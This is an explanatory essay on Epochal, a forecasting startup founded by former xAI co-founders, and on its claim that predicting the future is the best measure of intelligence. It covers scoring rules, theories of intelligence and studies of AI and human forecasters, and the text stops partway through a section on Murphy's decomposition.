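# Epochal's thesis that predicting the future is the best measure of intelligence

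## What Epochal claims and the ideas needed to follow it

Epochal is an AI company that aims to build models that forecast real events better than people can. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, three co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced it on 24 November 2026. Its first product, Time Portal, lets AI systems search the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past. In its launch post, the company claims that the best measure of intelligence is the ability to predict the future, which requires a deep understanding of the real world. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), reported this claim and the company's statement that superhuman forecasting will reshape nearly every industry because "every decision is a prediction".

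Other companies were already building AI forecasters. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, sorts the earlier work into two lines. Time-series models, such as Nixtla's TimeGPT and Google's TimesFM, look for patterns in past numbers. They predict sales or electricity demand well but do badly when a war or a new policy breaks the pattern. The other line uses language models that read news and company reports and check sources against each other, much as a human analyst would. Its best-known firms are FutureSearch and Mantic, and Epochal belongs to it too. Five days before Epochal's launch, Scott Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The idea that a machine can forecast well was therefore no longer daring, but Epochal's claims about intelligence and about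 how a machine should learn to forecast were.

### The founders, the money and the plans

All three men were on the founding team that xAI announced in July 2023. *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, 量子位, gives the fullest account of their careers. Zhang, Epochal's chief executive, earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto, where he studied how to train and optimise neural networks. According to 雷峰网, he also worked there on uncertainty estimation, which means getting a model to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. This is close to what a forecaster does. At xAI he helped run the training of Grok, the company's family of language models, and led the products Grok Code and Grok Imagine.

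Dai came to xAI from Google Brain. In 2019 he helped develop Transformer-XL, which let a language model use text beyond a fixed-length window, and XLNet, which for a while outscored Google's BERT on several language tasks. Kroiss came from DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. At xAI he worked on training infrastructure and, with Zhang, on coding models.

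SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and reorganised it. About a month later Zhang and Dai left in the same week, and news of Kroiss's departure followed within two weeks. Their new company has also hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the other people it has named come from xAI: Alex Bocharoff, a machine learning engineer who also worked at Cloudflare, and Frank Luan, who led a data team.

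Zhang is Epochal's only reported investor. Bloomberg put his stake at $100 million. InternetUA's summary of that report, *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026), attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter and adds that Epochal declined to comment on its funding. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, writes that Zhang has already paid the money in, while 东方财富网 writes that he will.

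Epochal has so far built Time Portal, a place to practise forecasting. Time Portal makes no predictions itself. Developers connect their own AI systems to it, and those systems then see only what was online at a chosen date. The team built it in 90 days, and Zhang calls it a "warm-up project". A limited version is free, though the reporter at 量子位 found that it worked only for users in the United States. The main project, a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that would help people make decisions, is still a plan. With the launch, Epochal published a test on 347 questions, which checked whether forecasts made inside Time Portal match forecasts made live. The company has not yet shown how well a model would forecast after training there.

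### Four claims

The launch texts run together four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One of Epochal's claims is that forecasting is the best test of an AI system, better than the exams, math problems and programming tasks that labs usually use to compare their models. Many people would accept the weaker claim that it is a good test. The company argues that nobody can forecast well without understanding how the world works. To show that forecasting is the best test, someone would have to define intelligence and then show that forecasting scores track it more closely than other scores do.

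Epochal also holds, as 雷峰网 retells it, that people grow wise by guessing from incomplete information, finding out they were wrong, and adjusting, rather than by memorising. The company wants to train a model the same way. It would place the model on a particular day in the past, show it only what people could see then, make it commit to a forecast, and correct it against what happened. The ambition, in the words of 量子位, is for AI to relive tens of millions of yesterdays. To settle whether this works, one could train one model this way, leave a matching model without the training, and compare their forecasts of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

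The founders base their training method on the view that today's AI has read nearly everything but lived through almost nothing. According to Constantin, they reason that models learn from an internet where they can already see how things turned out, while people have to choose before they know. A history of the 2008 financial crisis, for example, is written by someone who knows which bank failed, so it includes the warning signs that mattered and leaves out most of the false alarms. A reader of such books could conclude that crises are easy to predict. But models also train on newspapers from 2007, whose writers didn't know what was coming. Still, a model reading those newspapers hasn't had to estimate the probability of an event in the next month and then find out whether it happened.

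The last claim, that every decision is a prediction, is the commercial one, because it makes forecasting skill something any industry might buy. The claim could mean loosely that every choice depends on some expectation about what will follow, or strictly that deciding is only predicting. The loose reading is enough to give a good forecaster customers, but a superhuman forecaster would automatically be a superhuman adviser only if the strict reading were true.

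Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Forecasting could be a mediocre measure of intelligence and still be worth a great deal of money. It could also be an excellent measure even if replaying the past does little to improve a model's forecasts. And a model might learn to forecast superbly from replayed history but still give poor advice, because the person asking needed help with something other than estimating probabilities.

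### Questions, answers and prices

A forecasting question here means a question about a future event with a deadline and a fixed rule for deciding the answer. "Will computers get good at chess?" doesn't qualify because it has neither. A closer example is in Epochal's publicity picture for Time Portal, which shows the date set to 31 December 1995 and a question about a computer's ability to beat a chess champion. The picture appears in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l'IA prédictive* (2026).

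Even that needs to be more precise. IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, lost that match, and won the rematch in May 1997. If the deadline had been the end of 1996, the answer would be yes if one game counts as beating the champion, but no if only a match counts. A question's resolution is the moment when the answer becomes known and someone records it. A forecaster who understands the chess perfectly can still get the answer wrong by misreading the rule for what counts as a win. Alexander makes a familiar complaint about how prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus treat their users over resolution criteria.

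A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on such questions. Epochal drew on two of them, Kalshi and Polymarket, for its test. In the simplest case, a contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 70 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and someone who thinks it is 60% likely expects to profit by selling, which pushes it down. The resulting price serves as a probability. It is roughly a running average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they will put behind them. Anyone can copy that price for free. The score earned by copying it is called the market baseline, and a forecaster who can't beat it has added no information beyond what the price already reflected.

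The human standard is the superforecaster, a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Alexander says that hiring a team of them for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is never simply right or wrong, so researchers usually grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for someone who knows nothing about the questions.

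Squaring the gap has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and exaggerating in either direction makes it worse. With a true chance of 0.7, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 0.9 gives 0.25, the same as always saying 0.5. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from chance. It is largest when the true chance is 0.5, and it remains even for a forecaster who knows every true probability.

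Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 60 of 200 questions end in yes. A forecaster who answers 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events happened, and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster answers 0.9 on 50 of the questions, 45 of which end in yes, and 0.1 on the other 150, 15 of which do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, entirely by separating the likely events from the unlikely ones. Epochal's claim that forecasting takes an understanding of the world has to rest on this ability.

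### Models, agents and practice

A language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. That text stops at a date called the model's training cutoff. The model has to reason about events after the cutoff, but it may simply remember events before it. For example, if any current model is asked to forecast from the end of 1995 whether a computer will beat Kasparov, it has already read many times that Deep Blue did. 雷峰网 makes the same point with the 2008 crisis, where a question meant to test a model's reasoning tests its memory instead. The site calls this a problem that Time Portal has not fully solved.

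Most AI forecasters are agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as web search and a command line. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes the typical one as a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand parts of the job to further copies. To the user it feels like any other AI, only slower and more expensive. An agent's forecast depends on its search results as well as the underlying model, which is why Epochal began with a search engine. Replayed forecasting means forecasting an event that has already resolved, with the answer withheld, and it is worthless if the agent can look the answer up.

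Epochal's plan calls for training models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when scoring is quick and reliable. 雷峰网 argues that coding models have improved so fast because running code against its tests shows at once whether it works. A forecast about next year's election can't be graded until next year. Replaying the past removes the wait because the outcomes are already known. Epochal calls this "Time as the universal verifier".

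The comparison with code is limited, because a program that fails a sound test has a fault, but a forecast can score badly without being a bad forecast. A forecast of 0.7 on an event that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.49, even if it was the best forecast anyone could have made. A single question can't separate bad judgement from bad luck, so training needs a great many questions for the luck to average out. This helps to explain why a company with this plan would start by collecting a trillion web pages.

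## Is predicting the future the best measure of intelligence?

Epochal's claim that predicting the future is the best measure of intelligence can be read in at least three ways. The strongest reading is that intelligence is prediction, and everything else a mind does comes from its ability to predict. The weakest is that forecasting well is a sign of intelligence, just as a large vocabulary is. Intelligent people tend to know many words, but intelligence doesn't consist of knowing them. The third reading falls between these two and is about testing. It holds that asking an AI system for forecasts may be the most useful way to measure its intelligence, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

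Epochal seems to be making a claim about how to test intelligence, because it treats forecasts as evidence of understanding the world, which is what it wants to measure. But the idea that intelligence is prediction is older, and if it were true, forecasts would seem like the obvious thing to grade.

### Theories that equate intelligence with prediction

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its purest form, a method for assigning a probability to the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. The method considers every computer program that would have printed the digits so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that print 1 next.

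The predictions depend mostly on the preference for short programs. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this preference in *Universal Intelligence* with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and its fifth value is 58. Both answers are consistent with the data. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data is known as Occam's razor.

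Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor built this way makes remarkably few avoidable mistakes. Let *q* be the true chance that the next digit is 1 and *p* the method's forecast. If some computable process generates the digits, then on average

Σ (*p* − *q*)² ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × *K*,

where the sum runs over every digit, forever, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the part of the Brier score that a forecaster controls. So across an endless run of forecasts, the total avoidable penalty stays below about 0.35 for each bit of that shortest description. No computer can run the method in full, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. It serves as an ideal, a picture of what perfect learning from experience would be.

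Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, reached a similar view by studying the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict what a person is about to see, hear and feel. If somebody moves your doorknob by an inch while you are out, you notice when you reach for it, because your brain had predicted it would be somewhere else. Hawkins called this the memory-prediction framework and considered prediction the foundation of intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that prediction is fundamental to life itself. He finds it unsurprising that a network trained to predict the next word has general abilities.

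*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future with five other definitions, using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good scientific definition should stay close to the word's ordinary meaning, be exact, lead to fruitful research and be simple. Prediction does well on fruitfulness and simplicity because predictions are fairly easy to check and people and machines can take the same test. It does worse on ordinary meaning, since a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent. Two people who both foresee rain would also count as equally intelligent even if only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen cites critics who add that prediction doesn't explain creativity or the ability to learn. Chen keeps prediction in the definition but adds the ability to benefit from what one predicts.

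Solomonoff and Hawkins are writing about a constant stream of small predictions, most of which nobody would put into words. A tennis player who returns a fast serve predicts well in Hawkins's sense but may have no idea who will win the next election. A language model has already made trillions of predictions of the next word, each with a definite right answer. If any kind of prediction were the best measure of intelligence, AI labs would have had that measure for years in the error rate they track during training. Yet Epochal's founders think these models have almost no lived experience, so they must mean a narrower skill, forecasting public events from incomplete information. A theory that equates intelligence with prediction in general gives no reason to single out that skill.

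### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter started from what psychologists had said about human intelligence. None of the ten definitions they begin with mentions prediction. What recurs is adapting to new situations and succeeding in them, which they condensed into a single phrase: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

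Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent, *π*, which can be any system that picks actions based on what has happened so far. After each action, the environment, *μ*, returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, as in Solomonoff's theory, so the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is larger for simpler environments. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 15 bits gets 1/32,768.

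The chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, because that program can get a little reward in almost any environment.

The formula adds up reward and does not use stated probabilities. Legg and Hutter describe an environment so complex that an agent has little hope of predicting its next observation, but where the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every agent gets the maximum score there, including one that does nothing. A forecasting test on the same environment would give the agents different scores, most of them low.

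Prediction matters here as a means to reward. The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Hutter named AIXI, weights each environment it might be in by its simplicity, much as Solomonoff's method weights programs. It works out what reward is likely to follow each action and takes the action with the best prospects. It therefore has to be extremely good at predicting whatever affects its reward, but can ignore the rest. A forecasting tournament would be one kind of environment in the formula, with reward depending on the Brier score, alongside chess, cooking and everything else a program could describe. On Legg and Hutter's account, then, a forecasting score measures intelligence in only one kind of environment.

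Nobody can use their formula to calculate Υ for any real system, because *K* is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection matters because the weights determine the ranking. If they favoured complicated environments, Deep Blue might rank higher. By contrast, anyone can compute a Brier score in a spreadsheet once the questions have resolved, which is some advantage for a company that wants to compare models next month.

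### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

François Chollet would reject both a forecasting score and a table of rewards, because each measures how well a system performs but not how much knowledge and experience it needed to do so. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. On this view, skill "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". With enough data and hand-coded knowledge, a builder can give a system nearly any level of skill at a given task without making it better at handling new ones.

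Suppose two models reach a Brier score of 0.15 on fresh questions, one after practising on a thousand resolved questions and the other after ten million. They would tie in a forecasting table, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Epochal plans to build skill through practice, by having a model relive tens of millions of past days. This might produce an excellent forecaster. But on Chollet's definition, the better the training works, the less useful the final score is as a measure of intelligence, unless the amount of practice is also reported.

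A forecasting test could take this into account. Legg and Hutter describe dynamic tests from psychology, in which the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches how quickly the person improves. A replay of the past could work the same way. The examiner would choose a subject the model has never practised, such as shipping insurance, have it forecast one month at a time, show it the answers after each forecast, and grade its improvement. That would be closer to Chollet's idea than grading only its final score.

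Chollet's practical test is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that ordinary people find easy but that are hard to solve by memorising or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark made from one kind of puzzle may measure a knack for that kind of puzzle. Chen points out that there isn't always a single answer to which of two students learns more efficiently. One may learn quickly until they have mastered 90% of a subject and then slow down, while the other starts slowly and overtakes them near the end.

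In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Mike Brock (2026) says he thinks everyone in this argument has assumed that intelligence is a quantity without first showing it. An IQ score only shows where a person stands relative to a group, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much of anything as a score of 70. He compares it to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which diamond is one step above corundum but about four times as hard. The Brier score is a true quantity, with a real zero, but it measures error. A model that halves its error has not necessarily doubled its intelligence, since the improvement might only come from a better news feed.

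The most serious reply to such doubts, as Brock acknowledges, goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he found that schoolchildren's results on different mental tests were correlated, and he inferred a common factor, which psychologists now call *g*, for general intelligence. If something similar holds for AI systems, we can define "the best measure" without settling what intelligence is, as the single test whose scores best predict performance on all the others.

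### The argument for forecasting as a test

Comparing AI systems with exams has two problems, because the answers may be in the training text and each exam covers one subject. Forecasting is meant to avoid both. No system can have memorised the answer, because it doesn't exist yet, and people can ask about the future of almost anything. A good forecast also needs a working model of the part of the world it concerns. If all of that holds, a system that forecasts well across subjects must understand a great deal.

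Others made this argument before Epochal. Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist whose team built the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, describes the benchmark in the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* as a place to measure "how clever or intelligent the language models are". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, uses the term "predictive intelligence".

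#### Does a good forecast need a model of the world?

In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) accepts that someone who understands a system can usually predict it for a while, but argues that successful prediction does not imply understanding. He considers this a matter of mathematical proof.

A forecaster can match the overall frequency of events without knowing anything about them. Take any series of yes-or-no events and forecast each one by repeating the last answer, giving 100% after a yes and 0% after a no. Over 1,000 events, the average forecast will match the share of yeses to within a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the events were, because nearly every yes produces a forecast of 100% for the next event. This forecaster would fail a finer check, since many of the events it called certain would not happen. But defensive forecasting, a method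 named by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, passes finer checks too. Before each forecast, the program reviews its past errors, gives most weight to those it made at similar probabilities, and picks a probability at which the weighted errors cancel out. In the long run, its 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time and its 80% forecasts about 80% of the time, even though it has no model of what produces the events.

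Recht extends the point from calibration to scoring rules like the Brier score, but the extended argument is weaker than it sounds. Methods for doing well on these scores are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best forecasting rule in a family the designer chose beforehand. If no rule in that family can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, the result resembles the calibrated forecaster who answers 0.3 to everything. To do better, the program needs informative facts about each case, and Recht's recipe begins with gathering as many as possible. Knowing which facts to gather may require understanding. Still, his argument refutes any claim that good calibration alone shows an understanding of how the world works.

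He also thinks that the best human forecasters work much like his algorithm. They find a set of similar past events, work out how often the outcome occurred, and adjust that figure slightly in response to the news. He calls this "mostly algorithmic bookkeeping". That is a fair description of how people forecast common events, but it fits rare ones less well. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) points out that analysts who had to predict the effects of the Syrian civil war had only a handful of other conflicts to compare it with, each different in ways that might matter. Deciding which past cases resemble the present one takes some idea of what causes what.

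Even where a forecast depends on understanding, its score also depends on access to information. Suppose two people forecast a series of takeover bids, half of which succeed. An insider has a source who is right 90% of the time, but reasons badly and treats every tip as certain. An outsider reasons flawlessly from public documents, which never justify more than 70% confidence either way. The insider's expected Brier score is 0.10 and the outsider's is 0.21, so a reader who sees only these scores would conclude that the insider is more intelligent. With the insider's source, however, the outsider would have scored 0.09. The better source would therefore improve the outsider's score by 0.12, while better reasoning would improve the insider's by only 0.01.

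AI forecasters also differ in what they know, because one may have a better search tool than another. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* accounts for this by also rating parts of the forecasting process on a five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 3.69 for its sources and 4.14 for how it put its reasoning together, while Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout got 2.97 and 2.29. The models differed more than twice as much in reasoning as in sources, which a forecasting score alone would not have shown. Both models are old now, but the method would work on newer ones. Time Portal could also help. If every agent searches the same archive as of the same date, they should differ less in what they know about the news, and more of the remaining difference between them will come from how they think.

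#### Can nobody memorise the answer?

For events that have not happened yet, this premise is sound, and it is the strongest point in forecasting's favour. An exam can leak into the training text. Next month's inflation figure can't. (A replayed question is another matter, because the answer may already be in the model's memory.)

Even a forecaster that can't memorise the answers can copy someone else's forecast. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions and on which lower scores are better. Leading models of 2024 scored about 0.136 on their own and about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. Members of the public scored about 0.121. Seeing the crowd's forecast improved the models' scores without making them more intelligent.

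A program that only copies crowd forecasts can also appear knowledgeable in a dozen fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events occurred, although they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A ten-line program could look up those probabilities, but it would repeat the crowds' mistakes in those areas.

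Knowing when other people's judgement is better than your own takes some intelligence, but reading a market price takes very little. A test can correct for this by giving credit only for improving on the market baseline, or by asking questions that have no market and no published forecast. Either change makes it a test of predicting what other people have missed, rather than simply of predicting the future.

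#### Do the questions span every field?

Twelve domains is broad by the standards of AI benchmarks, but forecasting questions can only test what fits their form, which needs a deadline and a fixed rule for deciding the answer. Proving a theorem, designing a bridge and noticing that a client has asked the wrong question don't take that form. Someone can always write a forecasting question about such work, such as whether anyone will prove a given conjecture by 2030, but answering it well requires a sense of how close mathematicians are rather than the ability to prove anything.

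A mathematician could prove deep theorems and still give silly probabilities for elections. Someone who thinks forecasting is the best measure of intelligence could reply that she is less intelligent than her theorems suggest. Hardly anyone uses the word that way, and Carnap's requirement that a definition stay close to ordinary usage is meant to rule out such replies. A more sensible reply is that she lacks practice at forecasting, which is probably true. But then her score reflects practice as well as intelligence, so Chollet's objection still applies.

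Ability makes no difference on some forecasting questions. For example, nobody can improve on a forecast of 50% for a fair coin toss. Legg and Hutter use a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the money if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" wins half the time, and no strategy does better. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. A forecasting test can therefore only separate systems on questions where there is something to find out, and nobody has a list of which real events those are. Nobody knows the best achievable score on a set of questions about next year either, unlike on a maths paper, so a model that stops improving may have reached its own limit or the limit of what anyone could foresee.

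Luck can even reward the worse thinker. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. Saying yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time, but on the thirteenth round the man shoots whoever says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should, at least on average, reward the choices most likely to succeed given what the player knew. A forecasting score comes close to doing this only over many questions.

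### How closely forecasting tracks other abilities

Forecasting is a plausible test of intelligence with known gaps, but whether it is a good one is partly an empirical question. Legg and Hutter explain that psychologists expect an intelligence test to agree with other signs of intelligence and to predict something beyond the test itself, such as later success at school. Epochal's published test instead compared forecasts that agents made inside Time Portal with forecasts they had made live. Constantin reports a correlation of 0.98. This is evidence that replaying a question gives much the same result as asking it live, but it doesn't show what the result measures.

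The best evidence on people comes from the tournaments that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast hundreds of events of interest to intelligence analysts, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the Brier score decided the winner. The Good Judgment Project, some of whose members co-wrote the 2023 paper, recruited volunteers from around the world and won in all four years. At the start of each year, it gave the volunteers psychological tests and a test of political knowledge. Mellers and colleagues report that people who did better at inductive reasoning, cognitive control and working with numbers made more accurate forecasts. So did people who were more open to evidence against their own views, and people who knew more about politics.

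Forecasting accuracy is a sign of intelligence, as the modest reading of Epochal's claim holds. It is also a sign of open-mindedness, which is closer to a habit or a temperament than to an ability, and of political knowledge, which comes from reading. An earlier paper from the project, published in 2015, covered more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, and noted that these volunteers were already above average in intelligence. That probably makes the link between intelligence and accuracy look weaker than it would in the whole population, just as height would seem to matter less in basketball to someone who studied only professional players.

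The project's experiments improved people's forecasting scores, presumably without changing their intelligence. Online training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. People randomly assigned to teams of roughly 10 to 15 did better than people working alone. Over half of the improvement from training, teamwork and grouping top forecasters into elite teams came from a reduction in noise, meaning scatter in people's judgements that has nothing to do with the event. The researchers had expected the improvement to come from less bias and more information. Forecasting scores therefore seem to depend partly on how steady a person's judgements are.

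IQ tests also link prediction to intelligence, since many of them ask people to continue a series of numbers or shapes. Chen cites work by Gamez, who argues on this basis that better predictors are likely to get higher IQ scores. The connection is real but gives Epochal's thesis only weak support, because the next shape in a puzzle follows from a pattern the test's designer put there, whereas real-world events such as elections have no designed pattern.

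The evidence is more mixed for AI systems. Foresight Arena recounts a 2023 study in which Schoenegger and Park entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament. On yes-or-no questions, it did not significantly beat answering 50% every time, even though it was among the most capable models at the time. The next year, Halawi and colleagues added news retrieval and a structured reasoning process to a language model and came close to the accuracy of human crowds. In another 2024 study, the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people. Much of that gain came from the added retrieval and reasoning process, or from combining several models. A forecasting score measures the whole system, so using it to rank the models themselves requires keeping everything else the same.

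*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) looked for a link between foresight and general ability. Models judged new business ventures before the outcomes were known, and the researchers measured how well each model's ranking agreed with the eventual results. They then compared foresight with scores on three standard benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which tests broad factual knowledge; LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; and Humanity's Last Exam, which sets expert-level problems that combine specialised knowledge with multi-step reasoning. Foresight was most closely related to scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper is right to treat this finding as exploratory, because models that are strong on one benchmark tend to be strong on the others, which makes it hard to tell which ability explains the better foresight.

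If forecasting scores do correlate with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, that would support the claim that forecasting takes more than recall. It would also slightly weaken the claim that forecasting is the best measure, because an exam that can be graded immediately would provide much of the same information as questions that take months to resolve. If the correlation turned out to be weak, forecasting would be measuring something the exam misses, and Epochal would have to show that this is closer to intelligence than what the exam measures. A correlation between two tests can't show which is better. That would require comparing how well each predicts a third thing people care about, such as how well a model does a job it has never done before.

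In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and most people would consider proving a famous conjecture as clear a display of intelligence as any. If forecasting is the best measure of intelligence, the models that wrote those proofs should also be at or near the top in forecasting. The venture study provides little evidence on this because none of its three benchmarks requires a long proof. A fair comparison would have to test the same models on both tasks, since a company's best prover and its best forecaster may be different systems. It would also give every model the same search tools and ask only forecasting questions without a market price to copy. If the best provers were still middling forecasters, their case would resemble the mathematician's, but researchers could test whether lack of practice was the reason by training the models to forecast and seeing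 how quickly they caught up.

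## How much a forecasting score can show

Even if forecasting is a fair test of intelligence, whoever runs the test has to distinguish skill from luck. They need both a scoring rule that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs and enough questions for good and bad luck to cancel out. Finding enough questions is hard because one event often settles many of them at once.

### Rules that make honesty pay

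A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report would give them a worse score on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, consider this property essential. The Brier score is strictly proper, so exaggerating a true chance of 0.7 to 0.9 worsened the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25 in the earlier example.

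Some natural-looking scoring rules fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a tournament penalizes forecasters by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3 seven times in ten and 0.7 the other three times, an average of 0.42. A forecast of 1 gets no penalty seven times in ten and a penalty of 1 the other three times, an average of only 0.30. Forecasters in this tournament should therefore round every belief to 0% or 100%. Counting correct calls has a similar fault, since a forecast of 51% scores as much as one of 99%.

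A prize can also weaken a proper score's incentive to report honest probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that if only the winner gets a reward, anyone in second or third place near the end should exaggerate their probabilities and hope to get lucky. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 contest as saying that he structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. AI developers may unintentionally favour exaggerated forecasts in the same way if they test many models and keep only the top scorer.

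The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the minus sign dropped, the score is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. If an event that the forecaster called impossible happens, the penalty is infinite.

Both rules are strictly proper, but they can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose 97 of 100 events happen, and a bold forecaster gave each a 99.9% chance while a cautious one gave each 90%. The bold forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.030 to 0.034, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.21 to 0.17, because each of the three misses adds a penalty of 6.9 before averaging. Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that such disagreements can arise whenever none of the forecasters is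 perfect, and recommends always reporting the logarithmic score. That score suits someone whom a single confident mistake could ruin, such as an insurer.

The logarithmic score is also more sensitive to wrongly recorded answers, which can make a good forecast look like a confident mistake. Paleka and colleagues mention an automated method of resolving questions that got 1% to 5% of them wrong. They calculate that if 3% of answers are wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who knows every true probability can improve their logarithmic score by never forecasting below about 6% or above about 94%.

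### Murphy's decomposition

A single average hides why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

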